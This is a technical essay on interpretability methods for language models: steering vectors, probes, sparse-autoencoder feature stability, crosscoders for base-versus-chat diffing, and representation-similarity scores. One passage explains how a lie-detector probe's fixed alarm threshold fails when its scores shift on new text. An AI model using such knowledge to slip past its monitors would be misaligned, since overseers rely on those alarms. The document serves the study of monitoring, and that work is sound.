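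Researchers also use one vector v as both a probe and a steering direction when they remove a direction from an activation h by subtracting v(v·h)/(v·v). Arditi and colleagues did this in 2024 with a mean-difference vector for refusal, which they also used for steering. The first v is a displacement and the second acts as a probe, so the operation survives only rotations, reflections and uniform scaling. With a separate probe w, subtracting v(w·h)/(w·v) would survive any invertible linear change of coordinates.

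### The causal inner product

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, tried to find the right way to measure angles at the last layer. As explained earlier, the predictions alone don't determine these angles, so determining them requires an extra principle.

They chose the principle that two concepts should be perpendicular if they can vary independently. English-to-French and male-to-female can, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian can't vary independently, since a word can't be French and Russian at once.

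To find a concept's direction, they average the differences between output vectors over many word pairs, such as "queen" minus "king". This direction works as a probe on the final representation, because the representation's dot product with "queen" minus "king" is the log-odds of the first word over the second. They then assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept is uncorrelated with its value on any freely varying one. Learning that a random word is French, for example, tells us little about whether it refers to a woman. Under this assumption, they can replace the ordinary dot product of two concept directions a and b by

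aᵀ C⁻¹ b

where C is the covariance matrix of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. If a change of coordinates multiplies all the output vectors by a matrix, the change in C⁻¹ cancels the changes in a and b, so this causal inner product is invariant. It also turns the probe a into a steering vector, C⁻¹a.

In tests on LLaMA-2 7B with 27 concepts, the word pairs for each concept pointed in a common direction, except for the concept linking a thing to its part. The directions for most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular. Given "Long live the", the model's top prediction was "king". Adding a small amount of the male-to-female steering vector changed it to "queen", and in the tests this vector didn't affect the choice between "king" and "King".

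However, the causal inner product isn't unique. Perpendicularity leaves d numbers undetermined (4,096 for this model). Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers, and they set them all to 1. They also don't address the intermediate layers, where most steering takes place.

Perpendicularity between concepts is also weaker evidence than it seems. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* reports that it appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. Multiplying by C⁻¹ evens out the spread of the output vectors, after which almost any two directions in thousands of dimensions are close to perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (Marinov, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) therefore examines the exceptions. For 28 contrasts between European languages in three models, the pairs that were not perpendicular tended to involve related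 languages, which is harder to explain as a side effect of the method.

Ordinary cosines may also carry some information about meaning. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) argue from a simplified mathematical model that training by gradient descent tends to make the directions for independent concepts nearly perpendicular in the ordinary sense. The coordinate system that training produces can be informative here, as it can with the large coordinates that Adam produces.

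Haufe's rule and the causal inner product both convert probes into steering vectors correctly in any coordinates, but they generally give different vectors, so we have to choose between them by how well their vectors steer the model.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, offer a third method, dual steering. They call adding a probe directly to an activation a "type mismatch". Instead, they compute the average output vector for each final representation, weighting each token by its predicted probability, and add the probe to that average. The average changes with the coordinates in the same way as a probe, so the addition makes sense in any frame. They then look for the representation that produces the new average. Among all representations with the desired probe score, its predictions have the smallest KL divergence from the original predictions.

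One test on Gemma-3-4B tried to change a verb to the third person. Adding the probe directly made the unrelated word "to" more likely along the way, while dual steering moved probability straight from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". The method assumes a good probe, and the theory directly covers only representations that feed into a softmax.

### Different steering vectors with the same effect

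Even in a fixed frame, many steering vectors may have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never determine which of them is the right one. For small displacements, adding v to the activation changes the logits by approximately Jv, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the logits with respect to the activation. If v₀ is in the null space of J, meaning Jv₀ = 0, then v and v + v₀ have the same effect.

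To test this, they steered Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B toward five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, using mean differences from 50 pairs of prompts. They then added random vectors of length 1, perpendicular to v, and scored the outputs with classifiers. The scores differed by an average of 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are conventionally considered negligible. They conclude that steering vectors are "fundamentally non-identifiable".

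I don't think these experiments establish a null space. A small change to a vector has a small effect whether or not the change lies in a null space. For instance, if v has length 10, adding a perpendicular vector of length 1 turns it by about 6 degrees.

The paper's appendix has a fairer test, in which the added vector is as long as v. If that vector were in the null space, the logits would hardly move. They moved 85 to 105% as much as when v was added to the unsteered model on Qwen, and 54 to 84% as much on Llama. The paper emphasizes that replacing v with a random vector of the same length changed the logits more than adding a perpendicular one did. But a replacement moves the activation about √2 times as far as an addition, so from distance alone, we would expect the addition to change the logits about 0.71 times as much as the replacement. The measured ratios were 0.67 to 0.73 for Qwen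 and 0.47 to 0.68 for Llama, so Llama's later layers may be less sensitive to some directions.

Venkatesh and Kurapath also estimate, from how activations vary across 200 prompts, that 86 to 94% of the activation space has no effect on the outputs. But activations from 200 prompts can't vary in more than 199 directions, regardless of how the later layers respond to the other directions. They acknowledge that they didn't check whether the space they measured coincides with the null space of J. Since J differs between prompts, the null space would also have to be the same for every prompt. J need not have a null space at all, because there are many more logits than coordinates.

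Their practical warning still holds, for a simpler reason. A classifier reduces the whole output to one number. A small displacement v changes that number by g·v for some vector g, so all small displacements with the same g·v get the same score. The displacement can therefore vary in d − 1 dimensions without changing the score, even if each vector affects the logits differently.

Steering vectors built by different methods often have similar effects. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave models questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, and steered them to mention the hint in their written reasoning. On one set of exam questions, vectors built by four different methods raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. Two of these vectors, one built from the model's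 own answers and the other from templates, had a cosine similarity of 0.80.

### Strength, thresholds and signs

Researchers usually add αv to an activation, where v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. Doubling v and halving α leaves αv unchanged, so a strength of 5 means little unless we know the lengths of both v and the activation. A displacement of length 5 is 10% of an activation of length 50 but 1% of one of length 500, and activations in the residual stream typically get longer from layer to layer.

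Conventions for scaling steering vectors differ. According to Yao and colleagues, one widely used method equalizes vector lengths across behaviours but not across layers, while another leaves them unchanged. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, scale each vector to length 1 and multiply it by the standard deviation of activations along it. A strength of 1 then means a shift of one standard deviation, so strengths remain comparable after a rotation or a uniform scaling. If the vector is the difference between two class means, one could also leave it unscaled. Adding it at full strength moves the average activation of one class to that of the other, in any coordinates.

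Probes have a similar problem with thresholds. A common measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Like a reward model's pairwise accuracy, AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying them all by a positive constant doesn't change it. But that rescaling can change which examples set off an alarm with a fixed threshold.

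A developer can't tell from a published AUROC how a monitor will behave at a given threshold. Suppose a lie detector's scores follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 0 for honest answers and 2 for lies. The AUROC is 0.92, and an alarm set at 1 catches 84% of lies and goes off for 16% of honest answers. If all the scores rise by 1 on a new kind of text, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the alarm goes off for half of the honest answers. A probe's AUROC may not predict the effect of steering either. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between the two across four kinds of hint.

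The sign of a direction is also a convention. Honest minus dishonest is the negative of dishonest minus honest, and methods that find the direction of greatest variation don't determine a sign. In one of Venkatesh and Kurapath's comparisons, a mean difference and a direction of greatest variation had a cosine of −0.54 but similar effects on sentiment. They describe the two vectors as pointing in nearly opposite directions, but unless something had fixed the second vector's sign, the cosine could equally have been 0.54. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* avoids this ambiguity by first making every direction point toward the behaviour.

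### Comparing directions at different depths

Kocielnik and colleagues built steering vectors for risk-taking at several middle layers in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between versions of the same vector was about 0.5 when they were two layers apart and near chance when they were eight layers apart. This is consistent with the cosine halving every two layers, which would give about 0.06 after eight. But vectors from one method, which averaged activations over the model's own answers in a risk-seeking role, kept a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even across 14 to 16 layers.

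Taking the cosine between two vectors in each layer and then averaging the cosines gave results about eight times as large as averaging each vector over the layers first and then taking the cosine.

Other results vary with the direction and the part of the network. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), which studies training for reasoning, found a cosine of 0.51 between the difference vectors at layers 4 and 5, and 0.18 between those at layers 4 and 12. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) found cosines above 0.95 between neighbouring layers late in the network, for a direction related to analogies. Eight independent rotations, each with a cosine of 0.95, would still leave a cosine of 0.66 between the first and last directions.

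Nguyen and colleagues compared vectors from different layers directly, using raw cosines. They took each vector from the layer where a probe worked best, which ranged from layer 12 to layer 41. One vector from an early layer steered well on other datasets but did not align with those datasets' vectors. They found this hard to interpret, but the difference in depth alone could explain it.

All layers of a standard transformer share one set of residual coordinates, so the cosine between directions from different layers is well defined. But the direction that represents a concept changes with depth, so a low cosine between directions from distant layers doesn't show that they represent different concepts.

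Steering can also work when a vector is moved to another layer. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) took a direction from layer 28 of Gemma-2-9B and found that adding it at earlier layers had an effect comparable to adding it at layer 28. This is probably because skip connections carry whatever is added at an early layer forward to layer 28. The vector can therefore work even if the model represents the concept differently at the earlier layer.

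### What a low cosine shows

If the steering vectors for honesty and refusal have a cosine of 0.05 at some layer, adding one hardly moves the activation along the other in the coordinates used. We can't conclude from this that honesty and refusal are separate in the model.

We should expect a low cosine by default. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero. Noise in the estimates also lowers cosines. Suppose two estimates of the honesty vector from separate data have a cosine of 0.3, and so do two estimates of the refusal vector. If the noise is independent, a true cosine of 0.6 between honesty and refusal will be measured as 0.18.

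*Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) shows how to check for this. It estimated emotion directions in a speech model from half of ten speakers and compared them with directions from the other half. The two estimates of anger had a cosine of 0.65, only slightly above the 0.60 between anger and surprise. If we expected anger to match itself perfectly, 0.60 would look like a clear difference between the two emotions. By contrast, the cosine between the two estimates of sadness was 0.58 higher than the cosine between sadness and the nearest other emotion. Shared speakers can also make directions look too similar, and they accounted for about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions.

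Perpendicular vectors can still depend on the same later computation. Kocielnik and colleagues derived one set of steering vectors from instructions to take risks and another from the model's own choices in two gambling games. The two sets were nearly perpendicular, and each kept about 92% of its effect on the model's play after the researchers removed its overlap with the other. But when they removed the other set's directions from the activations at every layer, the instruction vectors kept 61% of their effect and the choice vectors kept 40%.

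A more direct test is to steer with each vector and measure both behaviours. Kocielnik and colleagues did this for models' self-reported appetite for risk and the risks they actually take. Vectors built from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests, but did not clearly change gambling in any of 40. By combining vectors of different kinds, they could also make a model describe itself as more cautious while it gambled more. The same test for honesty and refusal would measure how often a model lies and how often it refuses under each vector, at several strengths.

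## Sparse-autoencoder features

To train a probe, a researcher has to choose a concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns thousands of directions from a model's activations without labels. Researchers try to interpret each direction by reading the texts that activate it. Some have hoped for a complete list of a model's features, which might let them check safety properties such as whether the model ever lies.

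An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into m numbers, where m is usually many times larger than the number of coordinates in h:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

Its decoder uses these numbers to rebuild the activation as a weighted sum of directions d₁ to d_m:

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m + b_dec

Each direction, together with its activation fᵢ, is called a latent or feature, and the full set of directions is the dictionary. Training minimizes

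‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_m)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, pushes most of the fᵢ to 0, so only a few latents are active on any one token. Many newer SAEs use a TopK rule instead, which keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to 0.

### Rotating and rescaling the activations

Suppose an engineer multiplies all activations by an invertible matrix A. As Yao and colleagues show, we can multiply the decoder directions by A and the encoder weights by A⁻¹, and every fᵢ stays the same. The error h − ĥ becomes A(h − ĥ). If A is a rotation or reflection, the error keeps its length, so the rotated dictionary is exactly as good for the rotated activations as the old one was for the old activations. (Retraining may not find it, since Adam's steps depend on the axes.)

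Doubling all the activations quadruples the squared reconstruction error but only doubles the sparsity penalty, so the penalty's weight λ also has to double to keep the same balance. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes multiplying the activations by one constant before training so that their average length is the square root of their dimension. A given λ then means the same thing for models of different sizes.

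Rescaling coordinates by different amounts can change which dictionary is best. Suppose a model's activations are (4, 0) on French text and (0, 3) on legal text, both equally common, and an SAE without biases has only one latent. If we ignore the sparsity penalty, a latent for French leaves a squared error of 9 on legal text, while a latent for legal text leaves 16 on French, so the SAE learns the French latent. If we halve the first coordinate and adjust the model's later weights to compensate, the legal latent leaves a squared error of only 4 on French, so the SAE learns the legal latent instead.

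A standard transformer's weights don't allow unequal rescaling in the residual stream, but researchers can introduce it when they preprocess activations. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tested whitening, which rotates activations onto their main directions of variation and divides each new coordinate by its standard deviation. They converted the reconstructions back before measuring the error, so whitening affected only the sparsity rule and the course of training. With an L1 penalty, whitening lowered the variance the SAEs explained from 81% to 77%, but raised the accuracy of classifiers that used a single latent from 76% to 81% and a score for removing spurious correlations from 0.18 to 0.27. With a TopK rule, the classifiers improved by about as much, but the spurious-correlation score didn't change significantly.

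### Why the directions have a fixed length

Each latent's activation is also measured in its own unit. A latent with activation 6 and direction (0.6, 0.8) adds (3.6, 4.8) to the reconstruction. If we halve its encoder weights and bias and double its direction, its activation falls to 3 and it still adds (3.6, 4.8), but its share of the L1 penalty falls from 6λ to 3λ. Training could keep shrinking activations and lengthening directions until the penalty was almost 0 and no longer made the activations sparse.

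*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) explains that the usual remedy is to hold every decoder direction at length 1. Anthropic instead multiplies each activation in the penalty by the length of its direction. In the example, the product is 6 both before the change (6 × 1) and after it (3 × 2), so shrinking the activation no longer lowers the penalty. After training, Anthropic rescales the latents so that their directions have length 1, which doesn't change any reconstruction.

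With either method, an activation of 6 means the latent adds a vector of length 6. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* observes that this makes activations comparable across features and training runs.

It doesn't make them comparable in importance, since later layers may respond strongly to a short displacement in one direction and hardly at all to a long one in another.

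Without a sparsity rule, the decoder could undo any invertible mixing of the latents. According to Yao and colleagues, a penalty on each activation leaves only reorderings and sign changes, and ReLU rules out the sign changes because it doesn't allow negative activations.

### Matching features from two training runs

All of these changes rewrite a single dictionary. But two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights (seeds) can learn dictionaries that no change of coordinates, units or order turns into each other. The loss has many local optima, and the seed affects which one training reaches. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE's features are unique, up to order and scale, if the SAE reconstructs every activation exactly, but real SAEs have some reconstruction error.

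*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) measures the overlap between two dictionaries using the following procedure.

1. Compute the cosine between every decoder direction in the first SAE and every one in the second.
2. Pair the latents one to one so that the average cosine is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm does this efficiently.
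3. Repeat both steps with the encoder weights.
4. Count a latent as shared if it has the same partner both times, with a cosine of at least 0.7 each time.

Two features with a cosine of 0.7 are about 46 degrees apart. This is far closer than chance in hundreds of dimensions, but features counted as "shared" can still differ noticeably. Cosines survive rotations but not unequal rescaling. One can also match latents by how strongly their activations correlate over the same texts. The result is the same in any coordinates, as long as the SAEs are converted along with the activations.

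Paulo and Belrose found that two SAEs with 131,000 latents, trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. SAEs with about 33,000 latents, trained on Pythia 160M, shared 42%. Among nine Pythia SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35% of a typical SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these latents had a clear meaning, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of Supreme Court cases. A concept's absence from one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

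These percentages may be too high, according to *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), because both SAEs saw the same data in the same order, which probably makes their features easier to match. A shared seed can also inflate the overlap. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used one seed for all the SAEs in its public Gemma Scope collection, so earlier successes in matching features between neighbouring layers may be partly due to the shared seed.

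The overlap also depends on how researchers train the SAE. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, penalized large weights in SAEs for Pythia-70M. The share of live features that recurred across seeds rose from under 2% to about 35%. But about 90% of the latents died, leaving 1,699 of 16,384 in one case, so the number of shared features rose proportionally much less, from fewer than 330 to roughly 600.

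### Unstable features in stable subspaces

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder direction with a cosine of at least 0.7. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Here are some of their results for different sparsity rules. (JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold.)

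| Sparsity rule | Average active latents | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 penalty gave the most reproducible features and the worst reconstruction. Further training made the TopK SAEs' features more stable only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The overlap is higher than Paulo and Belrose found, partly because this test leaves out the encoder, but the models and layers also differ.

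Removing the unstable features increased the reconstruction error and GPT-2's loss much less than removing a quarter as many stable features. The unstable features were also active less often, and automatic explanations described 39% of them in terms of substrings, compared with 11% of stable features.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that many unstable features are different ways of dividing up the same subspace. Suppose an activation is (3, 1). We can write it as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), or as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Both descriptions use two positive latents, so a TopK rule with k = 2 does not distinguish between them. The two pairs of features are different but span the same plane. At a threshold of 0.7 they would still count as matches, because (1, 0) and (1, −1) have a cosine of 0.71, as do (0, 1) and (1, 1).

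They tested this idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in one plane. SAEs trained with different seeds recovered the other 80 almost perfectly, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions spanned by one SAE's unstable features also fitted the unstable features of other SAEs well.

However, this subspace is large. Its effective dimension was 59 to 65% of the full space, compared with about 80% for stable features. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions contains, on average, 60% of a vector's squared length, so some overlap is guaranteed. The artificial data show that ambiguity within a subspace can produce unstable features, but Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not explain all unstable features in real models.

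### Changing the width

Researchers must also choose the SAE's width, which is its number of latents. Leask and colleagues asked whether any width gives canonical features, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further.

"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests whether smaller SAEs are complete by inserting latents from larger ones. A latent that improves the reconstruction carries information the smaller SAE missed, while one that worsens it mostly duplicates existing latents. Testing every combination would take too long, so the paper approximates the test with each latent's highest cosine similarity to any latent in the smaller SAE, using a threshold of 0.7 for GPT-2 and 0.4 for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,536 latents in one SAE, 657 had no close counterpart in an SAE with 768 latents, including one for the phrase "make sure".

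Larger SAEs also combine features. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. Six latents are enough, with two active at a time, but an SAE with nine latents can have one for each combination, such as "blue square". Only one latent is then active at a time, so the sparsity rule favours the combinations even if the model handles colour and shape separately.

Leask and colleagues looked for such combinations by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into parts including ones related to science, famous people, Germany and words beginning with a capital E. These decompositions explained only 55% of the variation in the directions, and splitting a direction doesn't show that the model uses the parts. Still, the results make it hard to treat any one SAE width as correct.

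Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) defend a more optimistic view in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sparse sum of fixed "atomic" directions and prove that, under certain conditions, wider SAEs recover more of these directions, starting with the most common. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents.

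At the 0.7 threshold, about 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match in all five larger SAEs. Matching features by activation instead gave 60% and 66% for the two models. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions, whereas the directions of greatest variation in the same collections mostly didn't match. Some broad features, such as one for words beginning with "a", split into narrower features in medium-width SAEs and returned in wider SAEs. This splitting disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active latents as the largest, so an overly strict sparsity rule may cause it.

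These results are compatible with the low overlap between seeds, because 70% of 4,096 features is about 2,900, or only 2% of the largest dictionary. A core of common features can therefore persist across widths while much of a large dictionary remains specific to one training run. It is not yet clear whether common features persist in the same way in chatbots.

### Features that seem new after chat training

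Developers turn a base model, which only continues text, into a chat model by training it further on conversations. To find out what this adds, researchers can train a crosscoder, a variant of the SAE that Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. It reads both models' activations on the same text and computes one shared set of latent activations fⱼ. Each latent has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activation:

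ĥ_base = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_base + b_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fⱼ dⱼ_chat + b_chat

The original version adds an L1 penalty of λfⱼ(‖dⱼ_base‖ + ‖dⱼ_chat‖) for each latent. If a latent's base direction has shrunk to almost nothing, it seems to represent something that exists only in the chat model. Researchers measure this by the relative norm difference:

Δ = ½ (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A latent scores 0.5 if its base and chat directions have equal length, and 1 if it has no base direction. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) calls latents above 0.9 "chat-only".

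Rotating either model's activations doesn't affect Δ, because each model has its own directions and rotation preserves their lengths. Rescaling does affect it. If an engineer multiplies the chat model's residual stream by 10 without changing its outputs, the chat model's directions must be ten times as long. A latent whose directions were equally long in both models then moves from 0.5 to 0.95 and counts as chat-only. To prevent this, researchers should scale both models' activations to the same average size before training the crosscoder.

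Even with matching units, Minder and colleagues found that the L1 penalty can make shared concepts look new, for two reasons.

**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 2 to the chat model's activation and one of length 0.4 to the base model's, and λ is 1. Fully reconstructing the base model's vector would reduce the squared error by 0.16 but add 0.4 to the penalty. Any shorter base direction would also add more to the penalty than it removes from the error, so training shrinks the base direction to 0. Δ is then 1, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the chat model's strength.

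In **latent decoupling**, a crosscoder learns two model-specific latents for a concept that both models share, so one concept looks like two. This can happen because the penalty doesn't favor a shared latent. Suppose the concept has the same strength in both models. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 2λ when its activation is 1. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent that are always active together have penalties of λ each, so the total is the same.

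To detect both problems, Minder and colleagues measured how much of each chat-only latent's contribution to the chat model was also present in the base model's activations. They checked the crosscoder's reconstruction and its error separately, since decoupling leaves the concept in the reconstruction and shrinkage leaves it in the error. This check compares the chat direction with the base model's activations, so it requires the two models to share coordinates. That assumption is reasonable for a chat model and its own base because further training mostly leaves the coordinates in place.

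They applied the test to the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents failed. They then trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, a rule that keeps only the largest activations across a batch of texts. This crosscoder has no penalty that shrinks directions, and a pair of duplicate latents uses two of the kept activations instead of the one that a shared latent would use. Most of its chat-only latents passed.

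They also tested whether the latents account for the chat model's behaviour by adding selected latents' chat contributions to the base model's activation, running the result through the chat model's remaining layers and measuring the KL divergence from the chat model's real predictions. Of the 3,176 BatchTopK latents, the half with the highest Δ reduced the divergence by 50% near the start of a response, while the other half reduced it by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, latents with a high Δ reduced the divergence no more than latents with a low Δ.

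The surviving latents include ones for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses. It is unclear whether chat training created these concepts because, as Minder and colleagues point out, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has become active in new situations. Over whole responses, the crosscoder's reconstruction error contained at least as much information about the chat model's behaviour as its latents did.

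*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compared Qwen and Llama using a newer design that reserves some latents for each model in advance. It found a Qwen-only feature that controls agreement with Chinese Communist Party narratives and a Llama-only one for American exceptionalism. The researchers chose how many latents to reserve, so the number of exclusive features isn't a finding about the models. The effects of steering with these features are much better evidence of how the models differ.

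### Which claims about features hold up

| Claim | Does it hold up? |
|---|---|
| This latent in this SAE responds to French text | Yes, as a claim about one dictionary |
| The model has a feature for French text | Only if similar latents recur across seeds, widths and sparsity rules |
| These features lie in a particular subspace | Often, even if the single features don't recur, but it needs a comparison with random subspaces of the same size |
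| The model has 40 features related to deception | No, the number depends on the SAE's width, sparsity rule and seed |
| The chat model has a feature that its base model lacks | Only after matching the units and looking for the feature in the base model's activations |
| Adding this latent's direction makes the model refuse | Yes, for the tested prompts and strength |

The last claim is the most secure because it doesn't depend on the dictionary. A decoder direction is a steering vector, and adding it has the same effect however the researcher found it.

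A latent can have a convincing explanation without reflecting anything the model learned. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic explanations of the latents could still score highly. Very few of those latents recurred across seeds, so testing for recurrence revealed a problem that the explanation scores did not.

Recurrence doesn't guarantee an effect on behaviour either. When Jedryszek and Crook steered Pythia-70M with randomly chosen latents, the text moved toward the concept in the latent's explanation in only 6.3% of trials. Their weight penalty made features much more reproducible, but the rate was still only 13.0%, even after they excluded latents without a valid explanation.

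## Scores of similarity between two models' representations

A crosscoder compares two models feature by feature, but many researchers want a single number that measures how similarly the models represent the same inputs. They run both models on n inputs and store the activations in two tables, X and Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. Row 5 comes from the same input in both tables, but column 5 of X has no particular connection with column 5 of Y. They usually subtract each column's mean, which removes the effect of where each coordinate's zero lies, and then compute one of four common scores.

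- **Canonical correlation analysis (CCA)** looks for a weighted sum of X's columns and a weighted sum of Y's columns that correlate as highly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for further pairs, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. An invertible linear map of X changes the weights but not the correlations.
- **Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) is ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖), where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. As the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains, this is the cosine between XXᵀ and YYᵀ, which contain the dot products between all pairs of inputs. Rotations preserve dot products, and uniform scaling cancels.
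- **Procrustes distance** is the smallest value of ‖X − YQ‖ over all rotations and reflections Q, after scaling X and Y to size 1. It runs from 0 to 1.41 and has the same invariances as CKA.
- **Mutual nearest neighbours** is the average share of each input's k nearest neighbours in X that are also among its k nearest in Y. Any change that keeps the order of each input's distances to the others leaves it the same, even a nonlinear one.

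These scores can disagree completely. Suppose one model places "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" at the corners of a rectangle, with coordinates of ±2 for age and ±1 for gender. A second model uses ±2 for age and ±4 for gender. The nearest neighbour of "man" is "woman" in the first model and "boy" in the second.

In a contrasting case, eight words form four pairs of synonyms, all on one line. The pairs are at −3, −1, 1 and 3 in one model and at −1, 3, −3 and 1 in the other, with the two synonyms in each pair almost touching. Every word's nearest neighbour is its synonym in both models, but the pairs' positions are uncorrelated across the two models.

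| Score | Rectangle, one side stretched | Synonym pairs, reordered |
|---|---|---|
| Mean canonical correlation | 1 | 0 |
| Linear CKA | 0.47 | 0 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.63 | 1.41 |
| Shared nearest neighbour (k = 1) | 0 | 1 |

By CCA, the two rectangles are identical and the two lines have nothing in common. By nearest neighbours, it is the other way round.

### Rotations or all linear maps

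CCA treats two representations as the same if an invertible linear map turns one into the other, on the grounds that the next layer of a network can undo such a map. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, argue that this discards too much information. They prove that a score with this invariance can't distinguish between representations that have at least as many independent coordinates as there are inputs. With 1,024 inputs and two models of 4,096 dimensions, the mean canonical correlation is normally 1 even if one model's activations are random noise, because each linear combination has 4,096 weights to fit only 1,024 values.

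They also point out that stretching the activations affects training. Gradient descent learns faster along directions in which activations vary more, and networks trained from different random starts tend to share those directions.

One test of these scores used ten copies of a small image network, each trained from different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, the most similar layer in another should be the one in the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3% of the time. CCA identified it 1.4% of the time with averaged correlations and 10.6% with averaged squared correlations. All the scores did reasonably well on transformers, so the test gives little reason to reject CCA there.

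In a transformer, the group of transformations to which a similarity score should be invariant depends on the place in the network. CKA suits the residual stream, but queries and keys can be stretched in some ways without changing a model's outputs, and this stretching can change the CKA between two models' keys.

Kornblith and colleagues show that CKA resembles CCA with each direction weighted by its variance, so a few high-variance directions can determine the score. In a language model, these could be the few very large coordinates that Adam tends to produce.

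### What equal outputs imply

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that, under a mild condition, the final representations of two models with identical predictions can differ only by an invertible linear map, which is the freedom described earlier. Below, h(x) is the final representation of text x, u_t is the output vector of token t, and primes mark the second model.

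1. In a softmax model, the log-odds of token a over token b are h(x)·(u_a − u_b). Both models give the same probabilities, so h′(x)·(u′_a − u′_b) = h(x)·(u_a − u_b).
2. Choose d pairs of tokens, where d is the dimension of h, and make the differences u_a − u_b the columns of a matrix L and the differences u′_a − u′_b the columns of L′. Then L′ᵀh′(x) = Lᵀh(x).
3. If both matrices are invertible, h′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀh(x). The same matrix converts h into h′ for every text.

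The condition, called diversity, requires d suitable pairs, and therefore at least d + 1 tokens. GPT-2 has enough tokens, with about 50,000 and far fewer dimensions. The theorem also covers GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers.

In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) drop the diversity condition and allow the two models to have different dimensions. Equal predictions then determine only the part of h that affects the logits, up to a linear map, and the rest can differ arbitrarily. They also prove that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold either in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is that a flat boundary separates the texts for which the model would answer "yes" to "Is the text written in English?" from those for which it would answer "no".

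### Nearly equal outputs

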